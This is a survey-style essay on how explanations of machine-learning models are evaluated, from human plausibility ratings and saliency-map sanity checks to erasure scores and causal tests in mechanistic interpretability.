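People understand and trust a model more readily when it fits their expectations, so if those expectations are wrong, an explanation that repeats them may score better than an accurate one. Herman worried that, over many studies, researchers would publish and copy the methods with the best scores, and the field would adapt to habits of human thinking that nobody meant to reward. Herman offered no experiment and made the conclusion conditional on such habits affecting the scores. The warning applies more to ratings than to prediction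 tests, where mistaken expectations lower people's scores.

One of Herman's remedies was to build explanations in two steps. A researcher first fits the most accurate decision tree, which might be 40 levels deep, and checks it against the model by computer. The researcher then cuts everything below the tenth level, and only this step needs testing on people. Anyone can then see how much less accurate the smaller tree is.

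### Why people cannot judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg went further in their 2020 opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, arguing that people's judgements of an explanation should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. Their reason was that someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. People without that understanding can only rate how convincing they find an explanation, which is its plausibility.

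The same reasoning rules out judging explanations against human annotations. Researchers often ask annotators to highlight the words that justify the correct label, then check whether an explanation picks out the same words. But the highlights show which words a careful reader would use, and the model may use others. If a model calls a film review negative because it mentions a certain actor, a faithful explanation has to highlight the actor's name, and it will score lower because the annotators didn't.

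Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the potential harm with a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. If the prediction really depends on the defendant's neighbourhood but the explanation convincingly cites previous convictions, the judge has no reason to look further, whereas an obviously silly explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

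An explanation can help people make better decisions without telling them anything true about the model. The paper illustrates this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who keeps the model's answer when content words are highlighted and reverses it when punctuation is highlighted will get all 100 right, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

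Nobody could build this exact system without already knowing which outputs are wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the case is extreme, but point out that any correlation between the plausibility of the explanations and the model's accuracy will improve users' performance. Such a correlation could easily arise by accident, for example if a model does best on short, clear texts, in which almost any highlighted word looks reasonable. The highlights would then help users spot likely errors. But an engineer who wanted to fix the model's 20 mistakes would learn nothing from them, and might waste time investigating why the model attends to commas.

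### Where the argument leaves prediction

These arguments count against using ratings, human highlights or task performance as evidence of faithfulness. They don't apply to prediction tests in the same way, because the observer doesn't judge the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg list Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation among the ways to check faithfulness. They discuss it under fidelity, the degree to which an explanation leads to the same outputs as the model. A computer can run an explanation that is itself a small program, such as a list of rules, and compare its outputs with the model's. For other kinds of explanation, a person can use them to predict the model's outputs. So the paper most critical of human evaluation still allows a human prediction test, provided that the person only converts explanations into outputs.

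The punctuation system would still score well on a carelessly designed prediction test. An observer who knows the correct answers to the 100 questions, and expects the model to get them right, will correctly predict 80 of its outputs. With the highlights, the observer also knows when the model is wrong and predicts all 100, a simulatability gain of 20 points. This gain comes from leakage, which Hase and Bansal's controls would remove. In their forward test, people would learn nothing about new examples from random words in earlier ones. In their counterfactual test, people already know whether the original output was correct.

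Even with these controls, a human prediction test can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. A low score may only mean that the observer couldn't use the explanation, as with the complete list of the loan model's weights. An observer can also predict every output correctly from an explanation that isn't faithful.

### Two models with the same outputs

Two banks could have loan models that approve everyone in the same district and refuse everyone else. The first model checks whether the applicant's postcode is on a list of approved postcodes. The second looks up the postcode's ethnic make-up in a stored census table and approves the applicant if one group exceeds a certain share of residents. The postcodes that pass happen to be the ones on the first bank's list.

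The two models give the same output for every form that anyone could fill in, so editing the form, which exposed the income rule, wouldn't reveal any difference between them. The explanation "This model approves areas where one ethnic group is large" is true only of the second model, but it leads to the same predictions about both. A regulator would still treat the two banks very differently. The difference would also matter to the second bank when it loaded a newer census, because its model might start approving other postcodes.

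Telling the models apart requires looking inside them, for instance by altering a figure in the census table to see whether the decision changes. Later researchers used such interventions on internal values as their main test of mechanistic explanations.

This argument applies only to claims about how a model gets from input to output. An applicant who only wants to know where to live to get a loan can ignore the difference between the two models, because the explanation "it approves people from this district" is true of both. But testers see only a sample of a large model's outputs, and knowing how the model computes them would help show whether an explanation will hold for other inputs.

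Researchers have nonetheless often treated matching outputs as evidence of matching reasoning. The survey *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) describes the common practice of explaining a neural network through a simpler model that imitates it. Evaluators usually score the imitation by how closely its performance matches the original's, although the survey notes that the two models usually work differently.

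Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on a similar assumption, that two models make the same predictions if, and only if, they reason in the same way. They presented it as a working definition that others had used and left the debate about its merits for later. Models that reason in the same way will give the same outputs, so if an explanation implies different outputs from the model's, something in it must be wrong. But models that give the same outputs don't always reason in the same way, as the two loan models show. This matters for a kind of disproof that Jacovi and Goldberg attribute to Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to copy another model's outputs while yielding different explanations. Under the assumption, this shows that the explanation method is unfaithful. But if the copies compute their outputs differently, the different explanations could all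 be correct.

### Randomising the model

A faithful explanation should change if the model changes completely, and this is easy to check by computer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to heat maps of image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block at a time, starting nearest the output. After 17 steps, nothing the network had learned was left. At each step, they produced the heat maps again and measured their similarity to the originals.

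In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a seven might be labelled "two", and trained a new network on them. This network can memorise the labels of over 95% of its training images but does no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces much the same heat maps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the maps can't show how images relate to labels. The researchers compare this to randomly reassigning the diagnoses of a set of CT scans. If an explanation stayed the same afterwards, it could not have shown how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

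Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the output. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its heat maps barely changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. The results for integrated gradients depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of weights, but the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the output, soon bore no relation to the originals. The outline remained because integrated gradients multiplies its scores by the pixel values, so the image is visible in the map whatever the weights are.

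Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces sharp transitions in an image without using a model. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps, and often marked the parts of the image that one would expect a classifier to use. This gives Herman's warning some experimental support, because anyone who chose an explanation method by looking at the results could easily have chosen one that ignored the model.

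Passing these tests shows only that a heat map depends on the weights, and the map could still mark the wrong pixels. Failing them may not be decisive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Its modified test used pictures with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heat maps change greatly when the weights are random, and takes this as a sign that they show the regions the model uses, though the test can't establish that.

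### Erasing what the explanation marks

An explanation that marks the important parts of an input makes a claim that one can test by removing those parts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven language datasets with human highlights, defined two scores for this. Let *x* be the full text, *r* the highlighted words, and *m* the probability that the model gives to the class it originally chose:

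comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the words it identifies as important should make the model less confident. Its sufficiency score should be low, despite the name, because the model should be about as confident with those words alone as with the full text.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 that "a moving film with a superb cast" is a positive review. Three explanations of this output might score as follows.

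| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moving", "superb" | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| "film", "cast" | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| "superb" | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The first explanation does well on both scores and the second badly on both. The third shows a weakness of the method. Either "superb" or "moving" is enough to make the model confident, so removing only one of them has almost no effect. A low comprehensiveness score therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored a word. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which they don't necessarily endorse.

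Because the datasets include human highlights, DeYoung and colleagues could compare plausibility and faithfulness for the same explanations. The table gives their results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Agreement runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the highest-scoring words are the ones people marked. For methods that rank every word, the researchers calculated a single comprehensiveness score by removing growing shares of the top-ranked words, up to half the text, and averaging the results. Attention refers to the weights a network gives to different words as it processes a text.

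| Method | Film reviews: agreement with people | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: agreement with people | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, the three methods rank in opposite orders on plausibility and faithfulness. People would agree most with attention, but removing the words LIME picked affected the model more. On e-SNLI, LIME came first on both. Plausibility and faithfulness therefore sometimes conflict, so checking whether people agree with an explanation can't replace testing it on the model.

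### Inputs unlike the training data

Erasing words from a text or patches from a photograph produces an input unlike anything the model was trained on. The model's confidence may then fall because it has lost important information or because the input is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked out 90% of the pixels in each image at random, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images blanked in the same way reached 63.53%. The blanked images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy must have come from the strangeness of the images.

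Their solution, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), was to delete the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, train new networks from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, using a ranking that put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

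On photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that use the mean square or the variance of the scores from many noisy copies of an image did far better than chance. The plain gradient had passed the randomisation tests, so a heat map can depend on what a network has learned and still be a poor guide to which pixels carry the information.

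The drawback of retraining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that they no longer test the network that the method explained. If the bank deleted postcodes from its records and trained a new model on the same 100 decisions, the new model could use income instead and get 90 of them right. Accuracy would drop by only ten points, even though the original model used nothing but the postcode.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) also found that ROAR scores often improved when heat maps were processed in ways that used neither the model nor the data, and so could not have added information about the model. The paper traced this to a bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than a solid patch.

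In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) questioned the objection. They argued that, for a single trained model, confidence undoubtedly fell because someone replaced part of the input, and that asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

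They still thought strange inputs were a problem, but for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on inputs unlike that data, a model's behaviour depends heavily on chance factors such as the random numbers used to start training. In their example, a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the tester replaces each word with a special "mask" symbol. This symbol never appeared in training, so the model's response to it is arbitrary, yet that response affects every explanation. This argument is about faithfulness tests, but it depends on what people take an explanation to mean.

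Their remedy was to add copies of the training texts with most of the words removed, so that the model learns to handle such texts. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It also lowered many of the faithfulness scores, with comprehensiveness falling by as much as 24 points for one method, so the high scores of ordinary models had come partly from their erratic behaviour on strange inputs. Unlike ROAR, the remedy lets researchers test individual explanations of the same model they will use. But it has to be done during training, so it can't help someone explain a model that is already trained.

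The same experiments showed how easy it is to optimise for an erasure score. Trying many random selections of words and keeping the best gave better sufficiency scores than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. On one dataset, the best selections made the model about 20 points more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues accepted optimising these scores once the training had changed. But a fragment that makes a model more confident than the full text does may not explain the model's decision on the full text. Herman feared that explanations would adapt to human evaluators, and they can also adapt to an automatic score.

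### Degrees of faithfulness

By 2020, researchers had used such tests to show that one method after another was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive, because every explanation simplifies the model and leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which the two diverge. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures of how faithful a method is, which would let researchers say when it is faithful enough to be useful. The degree might vary between models and tasks, so a method could be good enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. It might also vary between inputs, so a user could trust the explanations of some decisions and not others.

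This is more realistic than a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, but it makes usefulness part of the standard again. We can't tell from an erasure score of 0.19 whether an explanation is good enough, and Colin and colleagues found no clear link between such scores and how well explanations prepare people to predict a model. Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on what it is for. Either of the two banks with identical outputs could tell an applicant that it lends only in one district, and that would be faithful enough for someone deciding where to apply. A regulator investigating ethnic discrimination would also need to know about the census table.

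In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) apply the same thinking to explanations written by language models, and say that an explanation's value depends on the user and the goal. They checked 200 answers from GPT-4 and found explanations in 137, of which 86 contained illustrative elements such as examples. They give the example of a pizza cut into 12 slices and shared out to explain 12 divided by 4. The pizza may help a child understand the answer even if it played no part in the calculation. But a developer who wants to know why a model gets other divisions wrong needs to know how the model calculates.

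## Causal tests of mechanistic explanations, and their limits (2020–2026)

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to work out how a model calculates its outputs. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that he wanted to distinguish this work from heat maps, which researchers had begun to distrust. A later definition compares it to recovering readable source code from compiled software.

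A mechanistic explanation identifies internal parts of a model and what each contributes to a behaviour. In one well-known example, a language model reads "ABABA" and continues with "B". It does this using attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Some heads locate an earlier "A" and act together with others that identify what came after it. This explanation leaves open how the model detects that the text repeats and how it turns the heads' results into an output.

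Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings of "mechanistic", including any research that looks inside a model and any research by a particular community. The narrowest meaning is the relevant one for a dispute about causes. It requires an explanation to make a causal claim about the model's internal values, or activations.

Observation alone can't show that a model uses a piece of information. Researchers often train a probe, a small program that reads some piece of information from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. Similarly, a probe may find information that plays no part in producing the output. To test this, researchers have to change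 the information in the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Removing and replacing parts

Ablation means removing what a part of a model contributes. If the part matters, the output should change. Researchers may set the part's activations to zero or replace them with their average over many inputs. They may also copy in the activations from a run on a different input, which is called activation patching.

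The most studied example concerns sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which GPT-2, a language model from 2019, should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed that a particular circuit, a small subset of the model's parts and connections, does this job. To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check how strongly the rest of the model still prefers "Mary" to "John":

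preference recovered = (score for "Mary" − score for "John", circuit only) ÷ (the same difference in the full model) × 100%

If the full model scores "Mary" four points higher than "John" and the circuit scores it three points higher, the circuit recovers 75% of the difference. This test shows whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not what each part of it does.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests claims about what a network's parts do. Suppose a network adds three single-digit numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and someone claims that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b*, stores *S* at a certain location, and then adds *c*. If that is right, only the sum of *a* and *b* should matter at that location. A researcher could run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations there with the ones from (3, 0, 8). Because *S* is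 3 in both cases, the output should stay at 6. Causal scrubbing makes many such replacements at once, and swaps in values from random inputs wherever the explanation implies that the values don't matter. A thorough version has to separate every path from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full procedure is often impractical for large models.

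### Predicting the effect of a swap

A complementary test inserts a value that should change the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using the same addition network. They write the explanation as a small algorithm, match each step to a location in the network, and then insert values at those locations, a procedure they call an interchange intervention.

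In one such intervention, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations at the location that supposedly holds *S*. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), replacing the activations at that location with the saved ones. According to the explanation, *S* is now 4 + 5 = 9 and *c* is still 3, so the network should output 12. If it outputs 6 as usual, the location has no effect on the result. An output of 15 would suggest that the location holds the sum of all three numbers.

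An output of 12 is encouraging but doesn't settle the matter. Two rival explanations, that the network first adds *b* and *c* or first adds *a* and *c*, also predict 12, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). Other swaps tell them apart:

| Network runs on | Inserted value comes from | Prediction if *a* + *b* comes first | Prediction if *b* + *c* comes first | Prediction if *a* + *c* comes first |
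|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 0, 9) | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| (5, 5, 5) | (1, 2, 3) | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| (2, 7, 1) | (3, 3, 8) | 7 | 13 | 18 |

If the network outputs 12, 7, 8 and 7, the correct explanation has predicted all four results and the other two have predicted only one each. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction, so it is 100% for the correct explanation and 25% for each of the others. On ordinary inputs, all three explanations would predict every output correctly.

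With the digits 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the predictions hold for every pair and every step of the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that it is a simpler description whose steps respond to interventions in the same way as the matching parts of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops this idea into a general theory for mechanistic interpretability.

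*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which the score separates models with the same outputs. A small network takes two true-or-false inputs and gives the right answer for all four combinations. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate steps, and each can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output matches the algorithm's in 26 of them, an accuracy of 81.25%. Further training on the results of such swaps raises the accuracy to 100%. The network's ordinary outputs stay the same, so no test on ordinary inputs could have revealed the difference.

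Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that classify the logical relation between two sentences. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network built on BERT was right on 88.5% of test examples, compared with 46.3% for an older kind of network. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did well because it computed the relations between matching phrases and combined them.

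The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had judged correctly and tried swaps between all of them. For each step of the logical algorithm, they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the predicted result. At least one swap in the group also had to change the output, because a location that does nothing will pass any test in which the output should stay the same. For almost every step, they found a sizeable group for BERT and a much smaller one for the older network. Probes detected information about how the sentences' object phrases were related almost everywhere the researchers looked, but swaps showed that BERT used it in only a few places.

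The explanation of BERT is therefore partial. It holds only within groups of examples that the researchers picked out after seeing the results, and they tested each step separately. But it states what a part of the network represents and what the network does with it, which a heat map could not do.

Interchange intervention accuracy is also a prediction score. The algorithm predicts how the model's output will respond to a change inside the model, much as people in counterfactual simulation predict how it will respond to a change in the input. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the score to measure faithfulness. Because no person has to make the predictions, an algorithm too long for anyone to follow could get a perfect score. An explanation in plain English can't be scored until someone turns it into an algorithm or has a language model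 make predictions from it, as is done with explanations of single neurons.

### Circuit scores and the choice of ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the difference between GPT-2's logits for the right and wrong names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other seemingly reasonable ways and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name, "John", the higher logit.

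One choice is whether to ablate parts or connections. Ablating a part changes its input to every later part, while ablating a connection changes its input to only one. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating parts. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores were much higher. When they ablated only at the word positions that the circuit specified, the typical score was well over 100%, even though this test was the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

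Scores were lower when the researchers replaced activations with those from a single other sentence rather than an average over many, though for connections the difference wasn't statistically significant. Scores were also lower when they ablated at every word position, and when they averaged the preferences over all sentences before calculating a percentage, rather than calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging. On some individual sentences, the circuit "recovered" tens of thousands of per cent, so the average can be good even if the circuit behaves nothing like the model on many sentences.

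A score above 100% doesn't mean a circuit is especially good. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies sentences that lead readers to expect the wrong grammatical structure. One of its circuits scored 3.48 (348%), meaning that its preference was almost three and a half times as strong as the full model's. The paper suggests that the circuit probably lacks many of the parts that counteract this preference.

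Miller and colleagues examined why the choice of ablation matters so much, using tiny networks compiled from short programs so that the correct algorithm was known. One network takes a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has a connection that carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every string, so replacing the connection's activations with those from another string changes nothing, and the connection seems to play no part. Setting the activations to zero removes the position information, and the network fails.

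Each test therefore has its own correct circuit. Miller and colleagues found that three circuit-finding programs could perfectly recover the circuits in these networks when each program was compared with the circuit for the matching kind of ablation. Conmy and colleagues had earlier concluded from the same networks that none of the three fully recovered the correct circuit. But the programs replace activations with those from other inputs, or approximate this, and Conmy and colleagues had compared them with the circuit needed when activations are set to zero.

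Different ablations answer different questions, which makes the choice between them look less arbitrary. Setting activations to zero shows everything GPT-2 needs to produce "Mary", including whatever makes it predict a name at all. Averaging over similar sentences with other names leaves that part in place, and shows only what makes the model produce one name rather than another. Tim Miller's 2017 survey of the social sciences found that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, which resembles the second question. But not every choice of ablation has such a rationale. Joseph Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier papers had used seven different procedures, so readers can't tell from the published scores alone whether one paper's circuit is more faithful than another's.

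### Swaps that work through unused parts

Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so swapping whole neurons may move too little information or too much. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for a combination of neurons that holds the information and swaps only that combination. Training adjusts the combination so that the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible.

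Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a swap can have exactly the predicted effect and still give a false picture of the model. The swap may produce that effect by activating what they call a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but normally doesn't.

One example is a three-cell network whose only task is to repeat a number. The first cell holds the number but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero. The third also holds the number, and the output is the third cell plus twice the second. For an input of 2, the cells contain 2, 0 and 2, and the output is 2.

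Suppose a researcher claims that the network stores the number as the sum of the first two cells, which does always equal the input. To test the claim, the researcher changes the sum from 2 to 6, the value it would have for an input of 6, by adding 2 to each of the two cells. The three cells now contain 4, 2 and 2, and the output is 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, as predicted. The same calculation works for any pair of numbers, so the claim has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Yet the network normally gets its answer from the third cell, which the researcher did not change.

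The swap succeeds because it puts the network in a state that no ordinary input could produce, much as erasing words from a text can produce an input unlike any in a model's training data. Checking each cell separately would expose the mistake, because the second cell never varies on ordinary inputs and changing the first alone has no effect. Makelov and colleagues likewise ask for additional evidence that the model really uses the combination, rather than rejecting this kind of test.

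Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly by replying that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. The false explanation is good enough for controlling the three-cell network, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what will happen if the third cell fails. This reply also means giving up the idea that a causal test identifies the model's actual mechanism, and judging the explanation by what people can do with it.

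### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether causal tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, with the same outputs but different intermediate steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and report whether either holds.

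The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively. They tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. They also searched for circuits first and then asked what each neuron in them might represent. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

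Most of these explanations are incompatible because they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but give different algorithms or place the algorithm in different parts of the network. When the researchers trained other networks on various logical operations, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match between algorithm and neurons, and none had only one circuit with only one interpretation. As they increased the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

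Such tiny tasks may exaggerate the problem. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs apart from random noise, so few swaps are available to tell the explanations apart. In the addition example, one swap fitted three explanations, but there were many other swaps to try. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained one network on several logical operations at once. The number of explanations fell, though the reduction levelled off after four operations. But a larger network has more parts that an explanation could refer to. They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large language models needs to show why.

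Preferring the simplest explanation that passes the tests did not narrow the choice to one in these experiments. The researchers also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different account of how a network works.

### When the mapping does the work

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's values. In the addition example, the mapping was a location in the network. Distributed alignment search allows combinations of neurons, but only linear ones, which add up the neurons' activations using fixed weights. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require mappings to be linear, and some research suggests that models store certain information nonlinearly.

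*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for swaps between possible inputs. The theory is therefore uninformative unless the mapping is restricted. The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts; that every layer's activations still determine the input; that every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output; and that the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

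The second and third assumptions make this possible. Since the activations determine the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from them and compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself. Since, for any desired output, some activations produce it, the mapping can translate the result of a swap into activations that make the network give the predicted answer. In the addition example, a network that adds *b* and *c* first could pass as one that adds *a* and *b* first, because the mapping would do the addition.

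Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings in practice, using the task with two names and Pythia, a family of language models. Of the four model sizes they tested, only the two larger ones learned the task. But with a powerful non-linear mapping, the researchers matched an algorithm for the task to models of all four sizes. They got 100% accuracy even with untrained models, whose weights were still random. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the match was almost perfect from the start.

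The choice of mapping also affected conclusions about where in a network a computation takes place. In a network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear mappings did much worse on the third layer than on earlier ones, which suggests that the third layer no longer holds the intermediate results in a usable form. With non-linear mappings, the difference between the layers disappeared.

The simplest reply is to restrict mappings to linear ones, and some evidence supports it. For the largest Pythia model, linear mappings approached a perfect match only late in training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, as one would expect if the score measured something about the model. But Sutter and colleagues could find no formal argument to justify the restriction. Linear mappings were sometimes more accurate than the model itself on the task, so they may also compute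 part of the answer. And if a model stores some information non-linearly, a linear mapping will miss it and may lead researchers to reject a correct explanation.

Another reply is to test the mapping on new cases. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the non-linear mapping's accuracy was low. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model handles names in general. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network would also help, as it did for heat maps in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. Both checks can expose a mapping that is too flexible, but neither proves that an explanation is correct. When researchers have no reason to assume that a model stores information linearly, Sutter and colleagues recommend weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, though they admit that earlier work on probes never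 settled how to do this.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If a causal test finds the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, one would expect that part to be the best place to change the behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of how language models store facts.

Earlier work had located facts by causal tracing. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and adds random noise to the representation of "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer outputs "Paris". The researcher then restores the original activations in one place at a time. Wherever this brings "Paris" back, the activations carry information needed for the answer. Researchers had used these results to decide which layers to edit when replacing a fact.

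Hase, Bansal and colleagues edited various layers and compared the success of the edits with the tracing results. The tracing results did not help identify the best layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results were related to edit success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

This limits what researchers can infer from a causal test, but it doesn't show that causal tracing gives false results. Restoring activations during one run is a different intervention from permanently changing weights, and an edit may succeed by overriding a fact in a layer that the fact merely passes through. An explanation may therefore correctly predict what happens when someone restores an activation and still not help anyone correct a model's mistake.

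### Whether causal accuracy is a well-defined target

One response to these difficulties is to test methods under common conditions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, specifies four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and another compares methods for finding where a model holds a particular intermediate value.

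In the second part, distributed alignment search did best. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time, did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of swaps that the benchmark uses for scoring. Even so, the benchmark lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions, which the earlier circuit scores did not allow. It can't show that those conditions are right for every purpose.

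Some philosophers doubt that there is a single right explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the true mechanism. They recommend judging a division of a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it matches the network's "real" structure. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, similarly holds that the lowest level of an explanation depends on practical considerations and on what the people concerned want to know.

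Distinguishing levels of explanation resolves some of the disagreement between explanations, but not all of it. An account of a network's neurons and an account of its layers can both be true, as can accounts of a cell and an organ. But many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found are rivals at the same level. Méloux and colleagues compare these rivals to two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Physicists manage well enough with both formulations, but rival explanations that point to different parts of a model may be a problem for a safety researcher who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour.

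Rabiza also describes a more demanding kind of evidence. Cammarata and colleagues studied a circuit that detects curves in an image classifier, wrote down the algorithm they believed it used, and set out to build it into a new network from scratch. Rebuilding a circuit this way requires specifying every step, so the result depends less on how the explanation is mapped onto the original network. But a rebuilt circuit that behaves like the original may still work differently inside.

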